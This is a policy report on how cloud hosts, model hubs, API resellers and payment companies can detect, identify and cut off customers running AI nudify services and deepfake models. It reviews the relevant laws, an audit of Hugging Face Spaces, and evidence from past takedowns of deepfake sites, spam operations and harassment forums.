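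Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court halted enforcement of Minnesota's nudification ban on October 2 while xAI appeals. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually consider a challenger's chances before pausing a law, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota, but it does not show which of xAI's arguments persuaded the judges. xAI sued only the attorney general, so it is less clear whether the order prevents victims from suing.

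### The federal 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including realistic fakes, of people without their consent. Since May 2026 it has also required certain websites and apps to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person pictured or their representative, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and the act does not let victims sue a site for ignoring a request.

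| | AB 621 | Minnesota's ban | Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies must act | Operators of nudify services and the companies that keep them running | Owners of tools that can nudify pictures | Sites that mainly carry users' posts, or that regularly publish intimate images without consent |
| What the company must do | Stop serving the site within 30 days of adequate evidence | Prevent nudification from the start | Remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |
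| Cloud host in case A | Covered, unless Section 230 protects it | Probably not covered | Not covered for renting out servers |

The federal rule would help most in case C, because the colleague can have the pictures removed from a social network without knowing who posted them. It does nothing about the copy on the computer of the man who made them. A model hub that displays users' sample images would probably have to remove a fake nude from a listing, but could leave up the model that made it, because a file of weights is not a picture of anyone. In case A, the nudify site might have the same duty to remove pictures, but an operator who ignores California's laws will probably ignore the FTC too.

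### Could federal law displace the state laws?

A proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws failed in Congress in July 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override many such laws, though not those that protect children. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so blocking one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

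The Justice Department moved in April 2026 to join xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In Minnesota it only filed a statement. Gizmodo reported the department's broader warning that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the industry. That is a policy argument, and to find a state law preempted, a court would normally need a federal law that conflicts with it or leaves no room for it. Minnesota's law goes further than the Take It Down Act, but a company can comply with both by preventing the images and removing any that appear.

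## What can each provider see, and can it identify the user?

A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what he is doing, or the reverse. In case A, the cloud host has the nudify operator's payment record and the IP addresses he logs in from, but it does not normally look at the pictures his software makes. In case B, the developer of the closed model can read every scam message the fraudster requests, but its only customer record is for the reseller. Under California's AB 621, the 30 days begin when a victim or prosecutor sends a provider evidence, partly because the provider may not have noticed anything wrong.

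The table shows what is typical, though contracts and settings vary a good deal.

| Provider | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see | What it can do after a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host that rents out servers | Account and payment details, login addresses, how hard the chips work, how much data moves | Prompts, pictures and model files on the customer's server | Match the server to an account, visit the public website, question the customer or cut him off |
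| Developer that runs a closed model | The account, the prompts and the outputs, for as long as it keeps logs | The people behind a business customer's account | Search recent logs, block certain requests |
| Model hub that stores files | The uploader's account, the files, their descriptions and sample images | What people do with a file after downloading it | Delete the listing, keep the uploader's records |
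| Model hub that runs models | All of that, plus the code of each app and the traffic to it | Which part of the traffic is a prompt, unless the hub builds a tool to find out | Test the app, switch it off |
| API reseller | Sign-up and payment details, and usually prompts and outputs | A user's real name, if an email address is enough to join | Block one user without affecting the others |
| Content delivery network | The site's account, visitors' addresses, the pages, and the address of the server behind them | How the customer made the pictures | Tell the victim who hosts the site, stop delivering it |
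| Payment processor | The merchant's name and bank details | The operator, if an intermediary collects the money | Close the merchant's account |

### Inside a rented server

A customer who rents a server gets something close to an empty computer and decides what to put on it. The host can measure how heavily the chips are used and how much data goes in and out, but these measurements would not distinguish the service in case A from a site that designs book covers, because both could run the same image model on the same chips. The host's engineers control the machines and could often read what is on them, but the contract usually limits when they may do so, and a customer can encrypt his files with keys that only he holds.

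Some newer chips also support confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the host's administrators can't read it. Nvidia documents this feature for two of its main AI chips, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while people are using them.

Privacy law adds further limits. A European host that processes personal data for a customer must generally follow that customer's instructions, which makes it awkward to search the customer's files for misconduct. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act leaves providers fairly free to look at what they store but restricts whom they can give it to.

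Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, considered what a cloud host could monitor. One option is to look for unusual patterns of computing. This might reveal misuse that needs an exceptional amount of computing, such as searching software for security flaws, though they are unsure that even this would stand out. Making a fake nude takes very little computing, so the method is of little use in case A.

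The host could also scan what customers do. This is easier when the host runs the model and the customer only sends requests, because an automated system can check each request and keep only those that look dangerous. A customer who runs his own model on rented hardware is much harder to monitor. The host might need better confidential computing techniques to check for harmful use without exposing the rest of the customer's work, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that scanning on the necessary scale would be lawful or commercially workable. The obstacles they describe seem real, although most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud computing, so they have a stake in the question.

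How much privacy customers lose depends heavily on how often the scanner is wrong. Suppose the invented cloud host, with 10,000 customers, ten of them harmful, uses a scanner that flags nine of the ten and 1 percent of the lawful customers. Its staff would then inspect about 109 accounts, about 100 of them belonging to lawful customers. Goemans and colleagues suggest combining signals, so that staff look at specific logs only if, for example, a suspicious request coincides with a jump in computing use and the verified customer has no legitimate reason for either. They add that nobody has yet studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is feasible.

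A company that runs the model itself can act much more easily. The model hub Civitai once relied on OctoML to generate images for its users, so OctoML could see the requests and block them. After an investigation found that OctoML executives thought some of these images might count as child sexual abuse material, the company added its own filter. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that the filter then blocked even a simple request for a nude woman, which named nobody and had no obvious victim.

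### Checking who rents the chips

Banks have to identify their customers, and some researchers want cloud companies to do the same. Ansari describes a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks for advanced AI development. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and others published in 2024, proposed a wider role for cloud companies, which would help secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules.

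These proposals mainly concern companies that train very powerful models. Ansari points out that such customers are large, easy to identify and committed to long computing jobs, whereas a company that serves a finished model handles a huge number of small requests, many of them from other software. The best-known legal thresholds have the same focus. A 2023 executive order by President Biden required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If one fake nude takes about 10¹⁵ operations, which is a rough guess, a nudify service would have to make 100 billion pictures to use that much computing.

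In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered smaller customers too. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities, collect details such as names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses, and make sure that their foreign resellers ran similar checks. A separate provision would have required them to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

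The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. Its reporting requirement came from the 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks came from a January 2021 order, so the revocation did not remove their legal basis.

Even if the rule had taken effect, the operator in case A could have tried to avoid its checks on foreigners by posing as an American. The rule was also limited to rented infrastructure on which customers run software of their choice, so it would not have covered an ordinary API reseller.

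A host can learn little from a KYC check about what a customer will do. The check is more useful after a misuse, because a verified name gives the police a lead and helps the host recognize the customer if he returns. A convincing false document removes both benefits. Goemans and colleagues also cite an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC rules for cloud providers are incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy.

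### What an audit of Hugging Face found

Outsiders can learn much more about a model hub, because so much of it is public. Hugging Face offers small apps called Spaces, which let visitors use a model in their browser. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) used three methods to examine these apps in *Unmoderated by Design*, a paper for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms.

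A 2026 letter to Hugging Face from Senator Maggie Hassan, published on the Joint Economic Committee's website, describes a code review of Hugging Face Spaces. The review collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task on June 25, 2026. A language model then read the code of nearly 500 Spaces that produce images or video, looking for any check on what users submit or receive. Only 3 percent, or about 15, had code that checked the output, and none checked the prompts or uploaded pictures.

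This would matter less if the models themselves refused such requests, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated photograph of a woman and one short request to undress her. Seven complied, without any attempt to trick them. Hassan's letter describes this as a test of nine Spaces, but the audit describes a test of the models behind them. A Space could block an image that its model would generate, though the code review suggests that few do.

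Finally, they put up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. The Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, the Spaces received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the audit.

| Submissions | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
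| Asked to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the photograph | 83% of the sexual ones | 655 |
| The person was a woman | 95% of those | 622 |
| Targeted a minor | 6.7% of the sexual ones | 53 |

About six in ten submissions were attempts to undress or sexualize the person in the photograph. Recognizable people, such as celebrities, accounted for only 3.6 percent.

The 73 percent may be too high, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual. They deliberately recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the submissions. Someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, which would count twice. People with ordinary editing jobs may also prefer better-known tools to a new Space that doesn't work.

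The study has other limits. A language model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked only some of its answers by hand. They don't know how many of the photographs showed real people. The code review covered only popular public Spaces and could have missed safeguards outside a Space's own code. These limits don't undermine the basic finding that people readily try to use general image editors to undress someone and that the apps rarely check.

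The experiment also showed that a stranger who puts up a Space can read the requests visitors send to it, even though the Space runs on Hugging Face's machines. Hugging Face could in principle connect those requests to visitors' IP addresses, but it would first have to identify and read the prompts passing through a huge number of apps that other people wrote.

Hugging Face reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. According to Hassan's letter, which relies on reporting by Wired, the company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers use and said it was working on the problem. Hassan asked what the company had tried and which technical limits had stopped it. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter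 to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal online content.

The company's answer is plausible, because each Space can handle requests in its own way, but a hub can find a dangerous app without reading every request. In August, an update to the project page for AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can make such images. This is better than reading requests in one respect, because it examines the apps without monitoring their visitors. The test would need repeating whenever an app changed, and it would not identify anyone who had used the app.

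### How hubs decide what to remove

A hub can also find many harmful models from their descriptions alone. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used public information on Hugging Face and Civitai to find almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. The hubs had this information and the uploaders' account records.

Models are harder to moderate than posts. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that a model can contain objectionable material, such as something it memorized in training, but is also a tool whose effects depend on the user. They begin with a case from 2022, in which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of 4chan, used it to publish more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

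The company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive first suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. Staff later blocked all access to the model. The first suggestion would have kept it available to researchers and anyone else who knew how to run it.

Gorwa and Veale describe several measures a hub can take short of deleting a model. It can make users accept conditions before downloading, encourage developers to build in safety features, or rely on licenses that forbid certain uses. They think many of the safety features are badly flawed and that moderation through licenses may not last. A license does little in case C, because the man at home can ignore it without the hub knowing. A record of who downloaded the model might help the police later, but it could be just a long list of email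 addresses. Hubs often ask uploaders for little more than an email address too, although a hub that falls under the *Russmedia* judgment would have to check further.

Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had taken down models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of President Biden. In Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (2025), the company said that it looked for violations itself and also acted on reports, but it did not answer follow-up questions about whether it was searching for deepfake porn models or relying on others to find them. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that the company more recently removed a model advertised for cyberattacks but left others available, and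 did not explain the difference.

This record can weaken a hub's claim that it did not know about a particular model. If the hub removes one listing and leaves up another with almost the same description, a plaintiff can argue that its staff probably saw both. But many of the legal tests require knowledge of a specific model, and general awareness that such models exist does not meet that requirement.

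### One account, thousands of users

Developers that run closed models keep far better records of use than hubs do. Ansari compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's AI service, and found that all four identify the account behind each request. Identifying the account is less than a full know-your-customer (KYC) check, since the name on it may be false. Anthropic's privacy policy also allows it to collect identity documents or biometric data in some circumstances.

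Providers may not keep the text of a request for long. By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, while Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain models. OpenAI can also agree to leave a customer's content out of the logs or to retain none. Suppose the fraudster in case B writes a message on March 1 and the victim's bank traces it to his account on April 15. Under these terms, OpenAI would have deleted its default log by then, but Google would still have its standard log. Both providers would probably keep the account record longer than the logs.

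When a user goes through a reseller, requests reach the developer from the reseller's servers, so the developer sees neither the user's name nor their internet address. Some developers let resellers attach a code to each request that stands for one user. The developer can then warn the reseller about a particular code, and the reseller can look up the user and block them without having to reveal the user's name to the developer.

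This works only if the reseller is honest and keeps track of the codes. Ansari counts companies that deploy a model among the parties that might cheat, and rates each control against four types of adversary at three levels of skill. Account identification and request tracing were adequate in two of the 12 combinations, partly effective in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in the other six.

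Even strict identity checks at sign-up don't stop a thief from using a stolen account, because the reseller checked the business that owns it. The logs also identify that business instead of the thief. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people who, it said, had used stolen customer credentials to reach its AI services and resold the access. Some of the buyers made fake intimate images of celebrities. To detect such theft, the provider has to notice a change in how the account is used. The real owner has good reason to help, since the thief is running up its bill.

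### From a picture to a name

In the United States, a victim can sue a person she can't name. She files her case against "John Doe" and asks the court for permission to send subpoenas earlier than usual. In case C the hub is of little use to her, because many people may have downloaded the same model, so she starts with the site where her colleague posted the pictures:

1. She subpoenas the site for the email address on his account, and for the internet address and time of each post.
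2. She finds out which access provider, such as a cable company, controls that internet address, and subpoenas it for the name of the subscriber.
3. She looks for evidence that connects the subscriber to the pictures. The subscriber may be his landlord or his employer, but only a few people may have had the original photograph.

Any of these steps can fail. The access provider may have deleted its records, or the man may have used a virtual private network, which replaces his internet address with one belonging to another company. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so she may need to know the exact second of the post.

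Courts also protect anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required plaintiffs to try to notify the anonymous speaker and to produce evidence for their claim before they could learn his name. Many courts now apply some version of this test. A woman who has both the original photograph and the fake should usually pass it, because she can produce both without knowing who made the fake.

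Section 230 does not normally block a subpoena for a user's identity, which requires the provider to produce records, not pay damages. But the Stored Communications Act generally prevents providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to private litigants. A plaintiff can get a user's name and IP address this way, but may not be able to get the user's messages. It is less clear how the act applies to prompts sent to an AI model.

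The operator in case A leaves records with more companies, including the domain seller, the cloud host and whoever handles his payments. Some of them may be abroad, where an American subpoena has no direct force, and he may have given each one a different false name. The special copyright subpoena may be quicker if the victim took the original photograph. Speed matters because most federal courts treat replacing "John Doe" with a real name as suing a new person, so the deadline for the claim may pass while she is still trying to identify him.

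Microsoft had more success identifying the people it was suing than most victims could expect. By February 2025 it had named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had its own server logs and a team of investigators, and a court had let it seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft said that some suspected members then emailed its lawyers to blame one another.

Sometimes the provider identifies the user without a lawsuit. American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for this material, and they can decide whether a report includes the user's email or internet address. They have no comparable federal duty to report fake nudes of adults or ordinary fraud.

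xAI's reports have become part of the lawsuit over Grok's images of children. According to Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, the center found by early 2026 that police could not act on 90 percent of xAI's reports because the company had left out information about its users. One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images from a photograph of her at age 11. The plaintiffs say xAI's report contained only the original photograph, without any of the generated images or the internet address, and that the company did not answer investigators' requests for that address for weeks.

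These are one side's allegations, and the 90 percent figure would be more informative alongside figures for other AI companies. If the figure is right, the failure is hard to excuse, because the stepfather allegedly used Grok directly and xAI did not have to ask a reseller who he was.

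## What happened when providers cut off harmful services?

In the invented example of a cloud host that checks its customers, the check stopped being worth its cost once about 77 percent of the harm it blocked moved to another host. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm moves in this way for a real AI service. But several providers have cut off harmful services, and researchers or reporters followed what happened next. Most of these providers acted because of payment companies, bad publicity or new laws, and hardly any because a court had held them liable. The cases are therefore better evidence of what wrongdoers do after a cut-off than of whether liability would make providers cut them off.

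### Civitai and the models that moved

Until May 2025, the model hub Civitai hosted tens of thousands of small add-on models, each of which let a general image model reproduce the likeness of one real person, usually a famous woman. In April, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, pressure from payment companies led the site to ban several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped users from making money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai lost its card payments anyway, and from May 23 users could no longer buy memberships or "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month Civitai banned all models of real people.

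Civitai attributed its ban on content depicting real people partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, while 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also credits payment processors and the outlet's own reporting. Payments were probably the main cause, because losing card payments cost Civitai money immediately, while the Take It Down Act's removal requirement was still a year away and covers pictures, not models.

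The site deleted at least 50,000 models. Its users had started saving copies before the ban, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They coordinated on the chat service Discord and shared a program that uploaded models in batches. On Hugging Face the files had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity. Instead, users entered a model's old name or address on a separate website, which gave them sample images and a link to the copy.

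About a tenth of the deleted models had therefore reappeared within two months. The true share is probably higher, because the uploading was continuing and the reporter could count only the copies he found. This share is also a poor measure of how much of the harm moved, since some models are used far more than others. The ban did make the models harder to find for anyone who had not heard of the separate website.

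That website also accepted a model's hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to find exact copies under any name, though even a slight change to a file changes its hash.

Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions, and the models were still up more than a week after his article. Transformer then sent the company a list of addresses. By July 24, 2025, Hugging Face had removed some of the listed models but left others up, and it had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the collection. Publicity caused these removals, which were mainly of models that a journalist had listed. One model on Transformer's list had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, so the company was hosting at least one such model before Civitai's ban.

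The ban did not remove all deepfake material from Civitai either. In early 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* cited MIT Technology Review's finding that users' deepfake requests, and the responses to them, were still available there.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, give a much larger number. In a May 2026 update, they searched both hubs for seven terms that they associate with abusive models: "realistic", "teen", "young", "girl", "petite", "nudif" and "undress". They found more than 29,000 models, most on Civitai. They warn that a term in a model's name does not show that the model specializes in abuse. This is a serious limitation, because "realistic" and "girl" could describe almost any portrait model. The search would also have missed a model named "Test model" that depicts a real actress.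 There is no matching count from before the ban, so the total cannot show whether the ban worked.

### Where did the users of MrDeepFakes go?

After Reddit banned a forum for sexual deepfakes, activity moved to MrDeepFakes, which opened about a week later, in 2018, and became the best-known site for them. On May 5, 2025, its operators announced that it had closed for good. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes the notice: "A critical service provider has terminated service permanently." The notice also said that the site had lost data and could not continue.

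The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week before Mr. Deepfakes shut down, but it is unclear whether the law played a part. In *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, 404 Media could not establish which provider had left or why. The loss of data may have mattered as much as the loss of the provider, since an operator can rent a new server in an afternoon, but that doesn't restore years of lost videos.

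*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines three other sites that host such images: 4chan and two large sexual forums, which it calls Website A and Website B. For each site, it compares 23 weeks of real activity in the deepfake section with a forecast of activity without the House vote and the closure. The forecast came from a "synthetic control", a mix of the site's other sexual sections, weighted so that their combined activity tracked the deepfake section's before the vote.

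| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also read a sample of 1,000 posts that had opened threads in the 4chan section and found that 86 percent requested fake sexual images. Many described the target as a girlfriend, wife, coworker or classmate. As a check, they repeated the comparison for each site's other sections, treating each as if it had been the one affected. None departed from its forecast as sharply as the three in the table. That result is weaker for 4chan, where they had only nine other sections to compare.

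They conclude that the pressure moved activity instead of reducing it. For these three sites, the claim that it did not reduce activity is well supported. It is less certain that the activity moved from MrDeepFakes, because the study did not follow individual users and the increases look too large for migration alone. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts in total, or roughly 134 a week over seven years, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many a week. Website A also gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks, whereas only 1,880 people had ever posted material on MrDeepFakes. The counts may not be fully comparable, but most of the newcomers probably came from somewhere else.

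AI image tools were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased activity in the deepfake sections but had little effect on those about feet or redheads. Website A began to exceed its forecast in mid-March, around a British online safety deadline and well before the House vote. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. The closure didn't stop people from making and sharing deepfakes, but it may not have caused much of the increase.

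### Nudify services after bans, lawsuits and seizures

PayPal banned Clothoff, one of the best-known nudify services. According to CBS News, Clothoff and similar sites then sent customers' payments through fake shops supposedly selling things like flowers or photography lessons. PayPal closed the accounts it found, and Clothoff opened more. Indicator reported that Clothoff's main site had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Traffic to the ten leading sites that Indicator tracked had also risen slightly, so that year's publicity, bans and lawsuits had not visibly reduced it.

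Legal action against operators has closed some sites. San Francisco's lawsuit had produced two settlements by February 2026, and 11 sites had shut down in California, according to Mantzarlis. But a site can block Californians and keep operating elsewhere.

Prosecutors can also seize a site's domain name without first finding its owner. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) describes federal seizures in June. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September New York prosecutors seized the domains of 12 sites with videos of more than 1,200 people. Both articles appeared too soon to show whether the sites returned under other names. An operator who still has the files needs only a new domain and a way to tell customers the new address. Reaching customers may be the harder part, because ISD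 found that just over half of the visits to the ten busiest nudify sites were direct, which usually means that people typed the address or had saved it.

The sharpest fall followed a change to Grok, a closed model. Public outrage over its sexualized pictures peaked in early January 2026, and regulators in several countries were threatening action. xAI first restricted image editing on X to paying users, then on January 14 added safeguards against undressing. ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November and April 1 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were from late December to January 11, and the count fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

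Some of that decline would have happened anyway as the fad passed. The posts are also requests rather than finished pictures, and ISD did not track whether the same people went to a nudify site instead. But ISD reported that Grok appeared to have stopped making the pictures people asked for, and no user had a copy of the model to use instead. The fraudster in case B would likewise have to find another supplier or switch to an open-weight model.

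### Spammers, their banks and their hosts

The strongest evidence that a cut-off can work comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how sellers of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software made money from spam. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, explains that they were looking for the resource that would cost a spammer the most to replace. From August to October 2010, they collected 968 million web addresses from spam, covering 17 million domains, and visited the sites automatically. They also bought goods, using a different card number for each order to identify the bank that took the money.

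Three banks handled the payments for about 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. According to ICIR, a research center where some of the team worked, one bank in Azerbaijan processed over 60 percent of the purchases. A spammer could register a new domain cheaply and in minutes, but persuading a new bank to accept a dubious merchant took time, paperwork and money.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, in *Priceless* (2012), studied what happened when brand owners tried to cut off card payments to sellers of copied goods. Researchers made test purchases with Visa cards, and the brand owners passed the results to Visa. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the card networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, so Visa warned the merchant's bank that it could be fined, and the bank investigated. Sellers struggled to replace the accounts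 they lost, and some closed or stopped taking Visa. The arrangement works much like a notice rule, except that the liability comes from a contract between private companies.

The sellers' payment processors eventually adapted. McCoy (2016) describes systems that accept orders from real customers but reject those that look like investigators' test purchases, using blacklists that the processors share. Investigators therefore have to keep finding new ways to pass as customers.

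Cutting off a host had a larger but shorter-lived effect. McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California, whose servers controlled several networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at *The Washington Post*, gave evidence of this to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both disconnected it. Estimates of the immediate drop in global spam ranged from about half to three-quarters. Google's email-filtering business measured a drop of roughly 70 percent and a return to the previous level by late March 2009. The hijacked computers remained infected, and the spammers needed only new servers to control them, or new machines to hijack.

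Publicity also drove the campaign against Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum that lost protection from Cloudflare in 2022 and then from a replacement, DDoS-Guard. In *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson found that users quickly moved to the messaging service Telegram and went back when the forum returned. The forum's activity still ended up at about half its earlier level, which suggests that many of its less committed members left.

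### Why some cut-offs worked better

| Cut-off | Main cause | Nearest substitute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai's ban | Payment pressure | Another free hub | At least a tenth of the models reappeared within two months |
| MrDeepFakes | Unknown | Larger forums that were already open | The site closed, but activity elsewhere rose |
| PayPal's ban on Clothoff | PayPal's own rules | New accounts behind fake shops | No visible fall in traffic |
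| Grok's new safeguards | Publicity and regulators | Nudify sites | Requests on X fell sharply |
| Spam sellers' bank accounts | Payment pressure | A few willing banks | Serious disruption, until processors learned to spot test purchases |
| McColo | Publicity | Other hosts | Spam recovered in about four months |
| Kiwi Farms | Publicity | Telegram, then new providers | The forum returned at about half its former activity |

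The spam sellers were vulnerable because few banks would take them and arranging a new account was slow. Visa's rules also bound every bank in its network, so a seller who switched banks faced the same complaint. By contrast, PayPal could close only its own accounts and Civitai could delete only its own listings. Spam dropped suddenly after the McColo shutdown because its two internet providers cut it off at almost the same time. Kiwi Farms shows that joint action doesn't always work, especially when the campaigners behind it lose interest.

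Nudify operators have more ways to get paid than spammers did in 2011. ISD found references to cryptocurrency on 24 of its 181 sites, probably an undercount, and at least four of the 28 sites it examined closely took Telegram Stars. Stars are an in-app currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores, but Apple and Google do not see how buyers spend them. Telegram runs the currency, so it is better placed to act. The companies that convert card payments into cryptocurrency might also be a weak point if there are only a few of them, as there were few banks willing to process spammers' payments.

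Kamachee and colleagues argue that making harmful services less convenient to use helps even when determined people can get around the obstacles. They cite research on film and music piracy in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. They think the effect could be especially useful against fake nudes, because many offenders are teenagers with little technical skill. That seems plausible for a boy who would use a website but not install an image model. The comparison with piracy is imperfect because there is no legal substitute for a fake nude of a classmate, as there is for a pirated film.

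None of these cases involved a cloud host switching off the chips that run a nudify service, which liability would encourage in case A. McColo is the closest comparison, and it suggests that the benefit would last weeks or months. A nudify operator might recover much faster than the spammers did, because he would have to move only a website and a model, while they had to regain control of thousands of hijacked computers.

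### Copies already on people's computers

The almost 35,000 deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues found on public hubs had been downloaded nearly 15 million times. Deleting a listing does not remove those copies. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, point out that models from before Civitai's ban may remain on users' machines or circulate in private channels. Hubs cannot see how often people use these copies, so neither the number of models deleted nor a fall in new uploads can show that people are making fewer of the pictures in case C.

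When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for explicit images, they got more than 179,000 results for the first generation of Stable Diffusion and 128 for the filtered version 2. This suggests that a filtered model is less useful for making nudes, but not that the filter reduced their total number, because people could still use the first generation.

Old copies may become less useful with age. An add-on normally works only with the family of image models it was made for, and it reproduces only the person whose pictures it was trained on. A user who wants to use a better image model or target a new victim will often need a new add-on. A hub that refuses to host new add-ons could slowly reduce abuse even though it can't recall old files, as long as users don't train their own or find them on another hub.

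## What lawful uses would liability put at risk?

A cloud host that has to pay for its customers' harmful uses, but earns little from their lawful ones, will tend to refuse or remove too much. Lawyers call it collateral censorship when a private company suppresses other people's speech, including lawful speech, to avoid liability for it. The law professor Jack Balkin described the problem in 1999. *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (Wu, 2011) builds on his work and explains why a company that carries speech is often more cautious than the person who wrote it.

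Someone who posts a complaint about a dishonest business may want to warn others, build a reputation or get revenge. The message board's operator gets none of these benefits, knows less about whether the complaint is true, and has less time to find out. The operator may earn money from advertising, but loses almost none by deleting one post. The writer could promise to cover the operator's legal costs, but that promise is worth little if the writer has no money. Wu points out that some of the most useful posts may be the first removed, because a true report of corporate wrongdoing is among the riskiest things a financial message board can carry.

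The hypothetical cloud host that earned $200 from a customer whose lawful work was worth $5,000 had the same reason to be too strict. But Wu does not think the risk of collateral censorship justifies immunity in every case. The argument fails if the company is itself the speaker, or if the law enforces a duty that only the company could have. For example, an internet provider that promises to scan email for viruses should have to keep its promise. By that reasoning, collateral censorship is a weak objection to a law that requires hosts to keep accurate customer records, although such a law can still harm people who need anonymity.

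### How often takedown notices are wrong

Wu expects a notice rule to cause over-removal too, because deleting whatever someone complains about is easier than judging the complaint. American copyright law has had a notice rule since 1998, so it offers a good test of this prediction. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, drew random samples from more than 108 million takedown requests that reached Lumen, a public archive, over six months. A team of law students and researchers compared each sampled request with the material it targeted. The sample sizes below come from their follow-up article, Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017), *Takedown in two worlds*.

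| | Google Web Search | Google Image Search |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the sample | 1,827 | 1,732 |
| Typical sender | Automated systems working for large entertainment companies | Individuals and small businesses |
| Typical target | File-sharing sites | Social media, personal websites and blogs |
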